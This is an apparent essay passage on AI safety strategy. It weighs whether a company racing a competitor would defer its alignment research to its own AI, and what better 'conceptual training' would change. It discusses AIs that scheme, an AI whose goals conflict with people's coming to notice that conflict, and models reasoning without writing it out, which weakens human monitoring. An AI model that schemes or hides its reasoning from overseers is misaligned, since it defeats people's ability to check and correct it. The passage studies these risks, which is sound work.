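If a reckless competitor is three months from an intelligence explosion, and preventing a disaster would take people 25 to 125 years of research, that research has to go 100 to 500 times as fast. If people check everything, methods such as debate might speed up the research tenfold, but probably not a hundredfold. The company would therefore have to defer to its AI. A weaker AI would be less able to scheme, and better conceptual training could let a smaller model do the job, which would also leave more time for testing.

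The benefit depends on what the company does with the improvement. Suppose it would otherwise need two more month-long rounds of scaling, and the conceptual training makes one of them unnecessary. If it stops after one round, it has a less powerful AI and an extra month to test it. If it keeps training until a fixed date, it gets a more powerful AI that is also better at strategy. A company that never hands over gains little, because people still have to check the work.

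Better reasoning could also make an AI more dangerous. One commenter described an AI whose goals conflict with people's, but which hasn't thought clearly enough to notice. Conceptual training might help it see the conflict. Another commenter suggested doing the training soon, while models still have to write out much of their reasoning. That may not last, because AISI found that models can do more and more without writing anything down.

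In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects advanced AI to become capable of good philosophy eventually, though he thinks getting there early might be important. He worries more about whether AI will be disposed to do it well. If disposition is the larger problem, benchmarks and training data that only raise ability would not solve it. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors conceded that making AI philosophically competent enough may be very difficult. Plan A would give many people years to work on this with roughly human-level AI, an opportunity that a company following the roadmap wouldn't have.

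An early handoff also gives up chances that a delay would preserve. During a six-month lead, the competitor might run into trouble, or governments might agree to slow everyone down, but a company that hands over to a scheming AI in the first month can't benefit from either.
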